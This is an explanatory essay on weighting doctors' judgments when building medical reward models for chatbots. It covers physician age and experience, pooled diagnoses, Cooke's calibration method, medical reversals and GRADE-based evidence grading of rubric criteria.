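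Older doctors may also have sicker patients. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* by studying hospitalists, doctors who treat only hospital patients and work scheduled shifts. Which hospitalist a patient gets depends largely on the day of admission, so comparing doctors within the same hospital comes close to assigning patients at random. The study covered 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 and over, treated by 18,854 doctors between 2011 and 2014. Older and younger doctors had patients with similar illnesses, but the patients' death rates differed even after adjustment for the remaining differences between them.

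| Doctor's age | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

If the doctors caused this gap, moving 77 patients from the oldest group of doctors to the youngest would prevent one death. But the gap depended on how many patients a doctor treated. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, the odds of a patient dying rose 19 percent for every ten years of the doctor's age, while age made no detectable difference among those with more than about 200. Steady practice may maintain doctors' skills, or doctors whose skills are fading may take on fewer patients.

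The study also can't separate aging from changes in training. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors probably started out in a different kind of practice. Today's young hospitalists may therefore not get worse as they age.

Later reviews disagree on the direction of the effect. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered research published after Choudhry and colleagues finished their search. Of its 63 evaluations, 43 percent favored experienced doctors on at least some measures, 35 percent found no link, and 22 percent favored less experienced ones. The advantage of experience was clearest for surgical safety.

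The most recent review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), found that patient mortality was generally lower with older surgeons, but lower with younger doctors in non-surgical care. Only three of its 17 studies concerned non-surgical care, and all 17 had at least a moderate risk of bias. Another meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found that mortality was about 14 percent higher with old surgeons than with middle-aged ones. The two findings on surgeons may be compatible if surgeons improve for decades and then decline, because the studies in the 2026 review used cutoffs for "older" that ranged from age 45 to 65.

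Years in practice are therefore a poor basis for weighting votes. In the calculations for the panel of nine, giving the wrong doctors more weight reduced accuracy far more than the right weights increased it, and a developer who relies on seniority can't be sure of favoring the right ones. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) tested seniority as a decision rule in simulated groups of family doctors who had diagnosed the same cases independently. Choosing the group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than relying on the average doctor, while deferring to the most experienced member reduced accuracy.

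### Practice with feedback

Experience does make people accurate in some jobs. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, was known for studying firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting fails the first because it offers few reliable cues.

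Medical specialties differ in how much feedback doctors get on their judgments. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman notes that anesthesiologists soon see the effects of what they do, while radiologists hear little about the tumors they miss. Twenty years of reading scans may therefore teach a radiologist less than one would expect. Kahneman and Klein also warned against using confidence as a guide to accuracy, since people can feel sure of their judgment even in fields where nobody can predict outcomes.

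Studies that measure experience by how often a doctor has done a particular task, rather than by years worked, fit this account. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia* covers 1,638 patients whom Finnish air ambulance doctors anesthetized before they reached a hospital. Of the patients whose doctor had done very few of these procedures, 38 percent died within 30 days, compared with 26 percent of those whose doctor had done the most. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 41 percent lower with the most practiced doctors.

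In *The influence of hospital volume and physician volume on early mortality*, patients with a rare and fast-moving leukemia were much less likely to die early if their doctor had treated many such patients. The number treated by the hospital made no difference. The risk of death within 30 days was about a tenth as high with the doctors who had treated the most, but this estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range from a fiftieth to two-thirds. Neither this study nor the one on anesthetists isolates judgment, since anesthetists also need manual skill, and good doctors may attract more patients in the first place.

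Specialization can help because a narrower field gives more practice on similar cases. The survey of heart attack treatments found that specialists knew more than generalists about which drugs work. But Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals can be expert at some of their tasks and not at others, so the weight given to each expert's judgment should depend on the type of question.

Labeling chatbot answers gives experts little of the feedback they need to develop good judgment. A doctor who prefers answer A never learns whether it would have helped the patient, so a doctor who has labeled 10,000 pairs may be no better at judging answers than one who has labeled 100. A developer could help by mixing in cases with known outcomes and telling the doctors how well they judged them.

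### Combining independent diagnoses

Radiologists may get little feedback on their own mistakes, but colleagues can correct some of them. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) applied several voting rules to radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. One was a majority vote on whether to call the woman back for more tests. Another was a quorum, which calls her back if at least a set number of radiologists want to. The groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

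The quorum is useful when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, a clinic might call a woman back when only three of nine radiologists suspect cancer. The radiologists then judge whether the scan shows signs of cancer, and someone else can decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied when a group of doctors diagnoses more accurately than its best member. They simulated groups using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, and compared each group's combined decisions with those of its most accurate member. The groups did better when their members were about equally accurate. If accuracy differed too much, Kurvers says in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, "it makes more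 sense to rely on the best diagnostician in the group".

If three doctors are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time raises that to 87 percent. This is worse than the best doctor alone, because the other two sometimes outvote a correct diagnosis. With the other two still at 70 percent, the majority beats the best doctor only if that doctor is right less than about 84 percent of the time. Above that point, the optimal weights derived earlier give the best doctor's vote more weight than the other two combined.

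Pooling also helps a developer who knows little about individual doctors, because the labels depend less on which doctors were available. Doctors vary widely in the share of real cancers they catch. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that combining five doctors' decisions cut this variation by 52 percent for breast cancer and 54 percent for skin cancer.

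However, most diagnosis is not a yes-or-no question. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) draws on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practice on written cases. Each person ranked possible diagnoses. The researchers combined these lists by giving 1 point to a person's first choice, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on, then adding up the points for each diagnosis. A list counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched one that the case's author had intended.

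Across 1,572 cases, individuals were right 62.5 percent of the time, pairs about 75 percent, groups of five about 80 percent and groups of nine 85.6 percent. This scoring favors groups, because the combined list usually has three diagnoses, while someone who lists only one has a single chance to be right. Even when each person and each group could give only one diagnosis, groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

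Seniority and specialization mattered much less than group size. Senior doctors were right 63.9 percent of the time and doctors in training 65.5 percent, a difference that chance could explain, though both did better than students (55.8 percent). On 166 cases within their own field, specialists scored 66.3 percent, barely above the 63.9 percent scored by people from other fields. The combined answers of two people from other fields scored 77.7 percent. A developer could do better with two independent opinions from people outside the field than with one from a specialist, at least on cases like these.

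The correct answers came from the doctors who wrote the cases, not from following patients, and all the cases were meant for teaching. Judges also had to decide whether differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticizes this step as slow and as another source of disagreement.

### Adding AI to the group

A larger study on the same platform, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), matched diagnoses automatically and added AI models to the groups. It used 2,133 cases, 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians and the answers of five language models. The five models combined did better than 85 percent of the physicians on the cases each physician had solved. Adding even one physician to a model still improved accuracy, although the average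 physician was less accurate than most of the models.

The reason is that physicians and models made different mistakes. Each model listed five diagnoses, and the correct one was missing in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. A single physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, and a group of five physicians did so in 55 to 65 percent. Because wrong answers were scattered over many diseases, the correct one could come first without a majority. For example, if three of nine doctors name the correct disease and the other six each name a different wrong one, the correct disease comes first with only a third of the votes.

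The models came from 2023 and early 2024. Current ones are much stronger, so physicians may now make up for the models' errors less often. The models also agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. This finding is more likely to last, since developers train their models on much of the same text. A developer who replaces five doctors with five AI judges could therefore get less information, even if the judges agree more often.

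Zöller and colleagues weighted the models by accuracy. They measured how often each source was right on a fifth of the cases, about 427, and tested the resulting weights on the rest. They gave all physicians one shared weight because many of the thousands on the platform had diagnosed only one case or a few, which was not enough data to weight them individually. The three levels of seniority performed similarly, so there was no reason to weight them differently.

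### Cooke's test questions

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described a method he had designed for that problem. It applies to estimates of quantities, such as how many patients in 1,000 will have a serious bleed on a certain drug. The experts also answer test questions from the same field, usually ten or more, to which only the analyst knows the answers.

For every question, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below the first, a 50 percent chance of falling below the second and a 95 percent chance of falling below the third. These numbers create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. On 20 test questions, the ideal result is 1, 9, 9 and 1. To measure how far an expert departs from this, the analyst calculates

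I = Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

where p_i is the expected share for each range and s_i the share observed. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and answers N questions, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a departure at least this large.

The score falls sharply as overconfidence increases. If an expert's results are 3, 7, 7 and 3, the truth fell outside their 90 percent range six times instead of the expected two, and they score about 0.10. With results of 5, 5, 5 and 5, the score is about 0.0001.

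Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward those who give uselessly wide ranges, so the method weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst usually sets the cutoff where the combined answer performs best on the test questions. In practice, a few experts often determine most of the result.

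The World Health Organization has used the method to estimate where foodborne disease comes from, and others have used it for nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When the researchers set the weights on 80 percent of the test questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had examined fewer studies and found no clear advantage for performance weights on questions that weren't used to set them.

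Performance weights beat equal weights on the held-out questions by producing combined ranges that were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who needs a precise estimate may accept that tradeoff, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid an overconfident reward model might reasonably prefer equal weights.

A developer could adapt Cooke's method to a choice between two chatbot answers by asking each doctor for the probability that A is more accurate than B, then checking those probabilities on cases where the more accurate answer is known. The test questions would have to resemble the disputed ones, which is difficult because questions usually have known answers only after research has settled them. Doctors who do well on the test questions may all be wrong about a question that research has not settled.

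### When the accepted practice fails a trial

Doctors once agreed, for example, that stroke patients should wear thigh-length compression stockings. People who can't walk after a stroke often develop blood clots in their legs, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill. The stockings were meant to stop blood from pooling by squeezing the legs. Doctors had used such stockings since the 1930s, and national stroke guidelines recommended them, although researchers had done little to test them in patients who had just had a stroke.

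The CLOTS trial, published in 2009, randomly assigned about 2,500 stroke patients to wear compression stockings or go without. Clots developed in 10.0 percent of those with stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Skin problems such as blisters and ulcers affected 5 percent of the patients with stockings and 1 percent of the others.

Doctors could hardly have learned this from experience on the ward. A doctor with 50 such patients a year would see about five clots whether or not the patients wore stockings, and could credit the stockings for the 45 who stayed well. Nine doctors asked in 2008 might well have all recommended stockings, and Bradley–Terry training on their answers would have taught the reward model to favor stockings with high confidence.

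This is one of the cases in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). The researchers looked for medical reversals, established practices that a later trial found to be no better than an older or less intensive one. They searched the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of 7,036 original articles, 3,017 reported randomized trials of a medical practice. In 1,373 of these the practice was new, and in another 1,229 it was established but the result was favorable or inconclusive. That left 415 possible reversals. The researchers dropped 19 because a systematic review contradicted the trial, leaving 396.

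The list includes drugs, operations, devices and screening tests from almost every field of medicine. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The researchers found no systematic reviews for the remaining 78.

The 396 reversals make up 13 percent of all the trials and 24 percent of the 1,644 trials of established practices. Trials are expensive, and researchers tend to propose them for practices they already doubt. They don't run trials to see whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, for example. So the 24 percent doesn't mean that a quarter of what doctors do is useless.

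The true error rate could be much lower or much higher than 24 percent. If 100 of 1,000 established practices didn't work, and researchers tested 30 percent of those and 10 percent of the others, 30 of their 120 trials would end in reversal, or 25 percent. The result would be the same if 500 of the 1,000 didn't work but their supporters discouraged trials, so that researchers tested 10 percent of them and 30 percent of the rest. In that case, 50 of 200 trials would end in reversal.

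Some entries on the list are also debatable. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include yearly mammograms for women in their forties because of a trial that enrolled 160,921 women aged 39 to 41. After almost 11 years, deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower among the women invited for screening. The margin of error ran from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher, so the trial did not settle whether screening reduces these deaths. The US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends screening from 40, though only every two years. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that others may classify some trials differently, and that they counted practices as established even if few doctors used them.

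The figure for cancer medicine is different. Several of the same researchers applied nearly the same method to three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*).

| | Three general journals | Three cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Trials of established practices | 1,644 | 495 |
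| Reversals | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all trials | 13% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of trials of established practices | 24% | 13% |

Oncologists may adopt fewer useless treatments, but the choice of what to test could also explain the gap. About two-thirds of the cancer trials tested something new, compared with less than half of those in the general journals. Money probably influences this choice, because companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might discredit a treatment they already sell. Haslam and colleagues cite a finding that 78 percent of cancer trials had some industry funding, while 41 percent of the reversals in their own study did.

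Haslam and colleagues also estimated how long each cancer practice had been in use before the trial that overturned it. The median was 9 years and the longest was 50. A reward model trained on oncologists' judgments during those years could have learned to favor these practices.

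## Grading the evidence instead of the expert

If nine doctors had voted unanimously for compression stockings in 2008, no way of counting or weighting their votes would have revealed the mistake. Asking which studies supported the advice would have helped more, and evidence grading makes that a routine step.

An international working group created GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) partly to fix the shortcomings of earlier rating systems (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012, *From the Trenches*). GRADE has two stages, one for rating the evidence and another for deciding what to recommend.

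### Rating certainty

A group using GRADE starts with a narrow question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. It then rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because a trial can be reliable on some outcomes and not others. For example, knowing who got which treatment may distort the staff's ratings of patients' pain but not their count of deaths.

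Randomized trials start at high certainty. Studies without randomization start at low certainty, because the patients who received the treatment may have differed from the others in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully correct. The group then looks for reasons to lower the rating. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists these reasons as follows.

| Reason to lower the rating | Typical problem |
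|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies |
| Imprecision | Too few patients to pin down the size of the effect |
| Inconsistency | Studies with conflicting results |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavorable studies never appeared in print |

Three things can raise the rating of a non-randomized study: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or remaining differences between the groups that would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

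A study with no comparison group can provide high-certainty evidence of a treatment's harms if those harms rarely occur without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went into hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. The study provides high-certainty evidence because people rarely develop these problems in any given month without the procedure.

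The result is one of four levels, which *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* defines roughly like this:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

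Dividing a continuum into four levels is somewhat arbitrary, according to the same protocol. Groups usually rate the evidence for the whole question at the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. For stockings in 2008, any trials in other kinds of patients would probably have lost at least one level for indirectness.

### From certainty to a recommendation

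Deciding what to do requires more than knowing how certain the evidence is. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) start with patients' values, including the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary considerations that matter most when the decision is for a whole population.

The recommendation is then either strong or conditional (also called weak). *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains that a strong recommendation means most patients should have the treatment, while a conditional one means different choices may suit different patients. *Core GRADE 7* allows strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances.

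This separation helps a developer for much the same reason that Coyne wanted to ask annotators about facts and values separately. When a recommendation is conditional, a good chatbot should probably explain the choice and ask what the patient cares about, so a rubric that rewards a firm yes or no would be a mistake.

*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a guideline on thyroid hormone that shows both stages and one of the special circumstances. The guideline addressed whether adults with subclinical hypothyroidism should take thyroid hormone. In this condition, a blood test points to a slightly underactive thyroid, but thyroid hormone levels are still normal.

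The panel had moderate to high certainty that the hormone makes little difference to quality of life, tiredness, depressive symptoms or weight, but only low certainty that it does any harm. If harm is critical to the decision, the overall rating is therefore low, which would normally permit only a conditional recommendation. The panel still made a strong recommendation against treatment, because it could be fairly sure that patients would gain nothing, and in that case even a doubtful harm is reason enough to avoid the drug.

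GRADE recognizes five situations in which weak evidence can justify a strong recommendation. One is a threat to life. For patients with a severe form of the fungal infection blastomycosis, amphotericin is known to be more toxic than the alternative, and there is only weak evidence that it might save more lives. The panel still strongly recommended it because the infection can kill. Three others are an uncertain benefit with a well-established harm, apparently equal benefits where one option is clearly safer or cheaper, and an uncertain benefit with a possible catastrophe. The European Society of Cardiology advises against combining blood thinners with antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin in patients with chronic artery disease. Yao and colleagues put this advice in the last group because the combination may cause serious bleeding.

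### Graders disagree too

Every step in GRADE requires judgment, so two people can rate the same evidence differently. Hartling and colleagues measured how often this happens among experienced reviewers. Two people independently rated the evidence in each of three reviews, on a lung infection in infants, torn shoulder tendons and pain relief after a hip fracture. Kappa could not be calculated where one rater gave the same rating every time, so the table shows percentage agreement for those cases.

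| | Infant lung infection | Torn shoulder tendons | Hip fracture pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings compared | 51 | 24 | 36 |
| Risk of bias | κ = 0.41 | 33% | κ = 0.06 |
| Consistency | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | κ = 0.18 | κ = 0.19 | κ = 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | κ = 0.44 | 58% | κ = 0.18 |

Agreement was high on consistency in two of the reviews but much lower on overall certainty, with kappas of 0.44 and 0.18. The figure for the HealthBench physicians, roughly 0.36, falls between these, but the comparison is loose because the tasks are so different.

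Precision was a problem in all three reviews. To say whether a result is precise enough, a rater needs to know how big a difference would change a doctor's decision, and in many fields nobody has agreed on that. So a rating that is supposed to concern only facts also depends on a judgment about what matters to patients. Other disagreements were about conventions. Some reviewers thought a single study was enough for a rating of "low" and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence.

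Better instructions would fix the second kind of disagreement more easily than the first, and some differences may be permanent. Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews that used different thresholds for calling a study's risk of bias high. One required a single serious flaw, another at least two out of seven, and the third at least three out of eight. Guyatt's group considers a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable. But they doubt anyone will ever settle the matter, because nobody knows how often such flaws distort results.

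Agreement can be much better. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), one reviewer rated evidence alongside each of three colleagues, and kappa was 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. We can't infer much about graders in general from only three pairs that all include the same person.

GRADE does record which points raters disagree on, information that is missing when two doctors simply pick different chatbot answers. If one grader lowered the rating for imprecision and the other didn't, a developer can see that and ask a third person about imprecision alone.

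### How much strong evidence guidelines have

Evidence grading can settle a dispute between doctors only if good evidence exists. Several audits have counted how often guidelines have such evidence.

Qureshi, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 American medical societies published from 2019 to 2023. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, examined those in 76 European and American heart guidelines. Skelin, Perkov-Stipičin and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation*, covered the European Society for Medical Oncology's cancer guidelines.

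| Guidelines | Recommendations | Top level of evidence | Weakest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US societies, 2019–2023 | 7,582 | 10% | 32% weak or very weak, 36% none or unrated |
| European and US cardiology, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 14% | 46% expert opinion |
| European oncology, current in 2022 | 1,823 | 30% | 49% without support from randomized trials |

The societies use different scales, so these numbers don't show that cancer doctors have better evidence than heart doctors. A missing rating also doesn't prove that no studies exist, since Qureshi and colleagues counted unclear ratings as missing. Gomes and colleagues found that 45 of the 47 European heart guidelines didn't report a systematic search for evidence, so studies may support some recommendations rated as "expert opinion" even though the panel never looked for them.

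Panels often make stronger recommendations than their evidence supports. In the American audit, 918 of the 2,303 strong recommendations (40 percent) had weak evidence, no evidence, or no evidence rating. Another 34 percent had moderate evidence, which GRADE allows for a strong recommendation, so the audit's figure of 73 percent with evidence weaker than "strong" overstates the problem. The strength of recommendations matched the evidence best in societies that used GRADE (kappa 0.77), followed by those with their own systems (0.60) and those that had modified GRADE (0.33).

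More research hasn't necessarily closed the gap. The current European cancer guidelines contain twice as many recommendations as the previous editions, partly because they cover more cancers. The share of top-graded recommendations that rested on evidence weaker than randomized trials rose from 29 to 37 percent.

Some strong recommendations based on weak evidence are legitimate. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) looked at eight Irish national guidelines that used GRADE. Of 151 strong recommendations, 64 percent were based on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies at all. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are hard to run and the stakes are high. Among the weakly supported recommendations that had at least some evidence, the researchers judged that about seven in ten fitted one of the five exceptions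 in which GRADE allows a strong recommendation, but none of the guidelines included this justification.

### Consensus and strong words

Yao and colleagues tested whether the way a panel works affects how far its recommendations go beyond the evidence. American heart and cancer societies label each recommendation evidence-based or consensus-based, and usually choose the consensus label when the evidence is thin. The researchers compared only recommendations with low-quality evidence, and counted a strong recommendation as unjustified if it fit none of the five exceptions.

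| Recommendations with low-quality evidence | Consensus-based | Evidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Heart: strong | 58% | 38% |
| Heart: strong and unjustified | 56% | 31% |
| Cancer: strong | 32% | 27% |
| Cancer: strong and unjustified | 25% | 9% |

Of the 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, only 66 fitted an exception. That is a far smaller share than in the Irish guidelines, probably in part because those dealt so much with emergencies.

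But an "unjustified" recommendation can still be wise. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is a strong recommendation to estimate each patient's risk before a heart valve procedure and discuss it with them. Few people would want a trial of that advice. GRADE users can issue such advice as an ungraded statement of good practice, and some of the excess may come from panels that graded it instead.

More worryingly, 113 of the 115 strong consensus-based recommendations in the heart guidelines favored doing something, and two advised against it. When panels used the evidence-based approach, 19 percent of their strong recommendations based on weak evidence advised against doing something. A reward model whose confidence was based on the word "strong" could therefore learn to favor tests and treatments that nobody has properly studied.

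### When the evidence runs out

Yao and colleagues object to the label "consensus-based" because every panel has to interpret the evidence and then agree on what to advise. Grading the evidence leaves experts with a narrower task. They mostly have to read strong evidence correctly, but they still rely on their own judgment when the evidence is thin, and a developer must then choose again between counting votes and weighting them.

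This would happen often, since expert opinion is the stated basis for nearly half of the cardiology recommendations. Evidence is especially thin for the patient with the irregular heartbeat, because heart-rhythm guidelines are among those where the top level of evidence supports fewer than one recommendation in ten. The share based on expert opinion is probably even higher for the questions on which doctors disagree. If Wennberg was right that variation in practice reflects uncertainty, disputes will be concentrated where trials are missing and grading can't decide them.

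A developer can still use a grade to decide how much confidence to place in the experts' verdict. For example, the developer could set the soft label to 0.95 when high-certainty evidence supports an answer, and cap it at 0.6 when certainty is low, however many doctors agree. A Bradley–Terry model would then learn a reward gap of 2.9 in the first case and at most 0.4 in the second. The unanimous vote for stockings would have produced a mild preference instead of near-certainty. These label values are illustrative, because GRADE defines its levels in words and gives no probabilities.

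### Weighting a rubric by evidence

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, propose building evidence grades directly into the reward. They argue that a reward built on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians' opinions, could teach a model the habits of individual doctors and the biases of particular regions.

Under their plan, each criterion would link to a clinical guideline, the guideline's GRADE rating would determine the criterion's weight in the score, and a contextual override would handle cases where the general rule doesn't fit. They also want to add feedback from patients' later outcomes. The plan is untested, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes it as only a proposal.

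The thyroid guideline shows how such a score might work. Suppose a patient with subclinical hypothyroidism asks a chatbot whether to take thyroid hormone, and the rubric for the answer has three criteria. The developer multiplies each criterion's importance, on the scale that Gunjal and colleagues use, by a number for the certainty of the evidence. All the weights below and the third criterion are illustrative.

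| Criterion | Importance | Certainty | Multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the hormone probably won't improve symptoms | 1.0 | Moderate | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Says the hormone may do harm | 0.7 | Low | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Suggests repeating the blood test first | 0.7 | Expert opinion | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The weights add up to 1.325. An answer that meets only the symptom criterion scores 0.80 / 1.325, or 0.60, and one that meets only the other two scores 0.525 / 1.325, or 0.40. Without the multipliers, the scores would be 0.42 and 0.58, so grading the evidence reverses the ranking.

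That depends on the multipliers, though. If they were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the scores would be 0.48 and 0.52, and the answer about harm would win again. GRADE ranks its levels but doesn't define the distances between them, so someone has to choose those distances, and that choice can matter as much as the evidence.

Now suppose the guideline doesn't cover patients who are trying to become pregnant, and this patient says she is. A contextual override would drop the criterion on symptoms. The score of the answer that met only this criterion would fall to 0, and the other answer's score would rise to 1. But someone has to foresee the exception to write the override, and the chatbot needs the context that triggers it. Missing context was the best-documented source of disagreement in HealthBench.

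### Weak evidence is not evidence against

The example also shows a problem with multiplying by certainty. The warning about harm gets half its normal weight because the evidence is weak, even though the panel made a strong recommendation because of that possible harm. Recommending amphotericin to someone whose infection could kill them would also get little reward. A model trained on this reward could learn to leave out warnings and emergency treatments that lack good trials, as if researchers had shown them to be wrong.

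One remedy is to weight criteria by the strength of the recommendation, since a panel has already considered the stakes. But the audits suggest that this would bring back much of the overconfidence that grading was supposed to remove, unless the developer first checked each strong recommendation against GRADE's exceptions.

A better remedy may be to keep the full weight and score how the answer describes the evidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) does this for AI agents that search the medical literature, using 65 questions drawn from Cochrane systematic reviews. An answer earns 3 points for the right direction of effect, 2 for a GRADE certainty rating within one level of the review's, and 1 for wording that fits the rating, such as "probably" for moderate certainty or "may" for low certainty. It loses 3 points for overclaiming.

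Under this approach, the answer that says thyroid hormone "may" do harm would get full credit for the criterion and score 0.58. If it stated the harm as fact, it would get no credit for the criterion and score 0.29.

Models seem to need training in matching the strength of their wording to the evidence. Gumus collected 780 answers from four open-weight models, which were allowed to find the Cochrane review itself. Unsuitable wording was the most common reason for losing points and affected between 19 and 33 percent of answers, depending on the model. In 78 percent of those cases, the wording was too strong. An AI judge graded the answers using rubrics that Gumus had drafted and physicians were still reviewing, but a second AI judge from another model family reached the same result on wording.

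### A benchmark built from one guideline

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt to automate such rubrics, and it is built from an American lung cancer guideline. An AI agent turns each question into GRADE's format, searches the guideline and the studies it cites, notes how certain the evidence is, and writes criteria from what it finds. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

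An answer earns credit for content that is essential, desirable or merely useful, and is penalized for errors according to how dangerous they are. The score is the credit minus the penalties, divided by the maximum credit. A single critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, sets the score to zero.

This formula doesn't account for the certainty of the evidence. The agent uses GRADE to find and judge evidence, but the weights depend on importance and danger, so GAPS doesn't penalize weak evidence and does little to reward strong evidence. Its search also ranks guidelines above systematic reviews and trials, although GRADE is a method for writing guidelines and doesn't treat them as a superior kind of study. Ranking them first can give expert opinion the same priority as the best evidence, and Skelin and colleagues mention research that found a shortage of high-quality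 evidence in this same publisher's guidelines.

Five senior clinicians checked the automated marking, which matched their consensus 90 percent of the time (kappa 0.77). This agreement shows that the AI judges can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right.

Chen and colleagues used GAPS to test finished models rather than to train new ones. GPT-5, the best of the five 2025 models they tested, averaged 0.72 on factual questions and 0.45 on questions with sparse or conflicting evidence, where the other four scored below 0.35. They conclude that models reason poorly under uncertainty. They may be right, but the test had only seven such questions, and these are also the questions where an answer that a reasonable doctor would accept is most likely to fail the rubric.

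### Missing regions and old editions

Guidelines don't cover all patients equally well. Mutisya and colleagues complain that HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and sometimes conflicts with guidelines in poorer countries. Weighting criteria by evidence could make this worse, because if researchers have run few trials on a disease, or ran them on patients elsewhere, the evidence ratings will be low and the criteria will count for less.

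Their answer is to use local guidelines, and they drew on Kenyan and South African ones as well as the World Health Organization's. GRADE helps here because it rates the evidence and makes recommendations in separate stages. A rating of how well a drug works can often carry over between countries, with a deduction for indirectness if the patients differ. The recommendation carries over less easily because it may depend on what a clinic can afford. A developer could therefore keep the ratings and take the recommendations from the patient's own country, though someone still has to decide what to do when local and international guidelines conflict.

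Coverage is also uneven between specialties. In the American audit, 9 guidelines from the College of Cardiology contained 1,076 recommendations, while 16 from the College of Physicians contained 63. If every recommendation became a criterion, the cardiologists would have 17 times as much influence on the reward, simply because they write longer guidelines.

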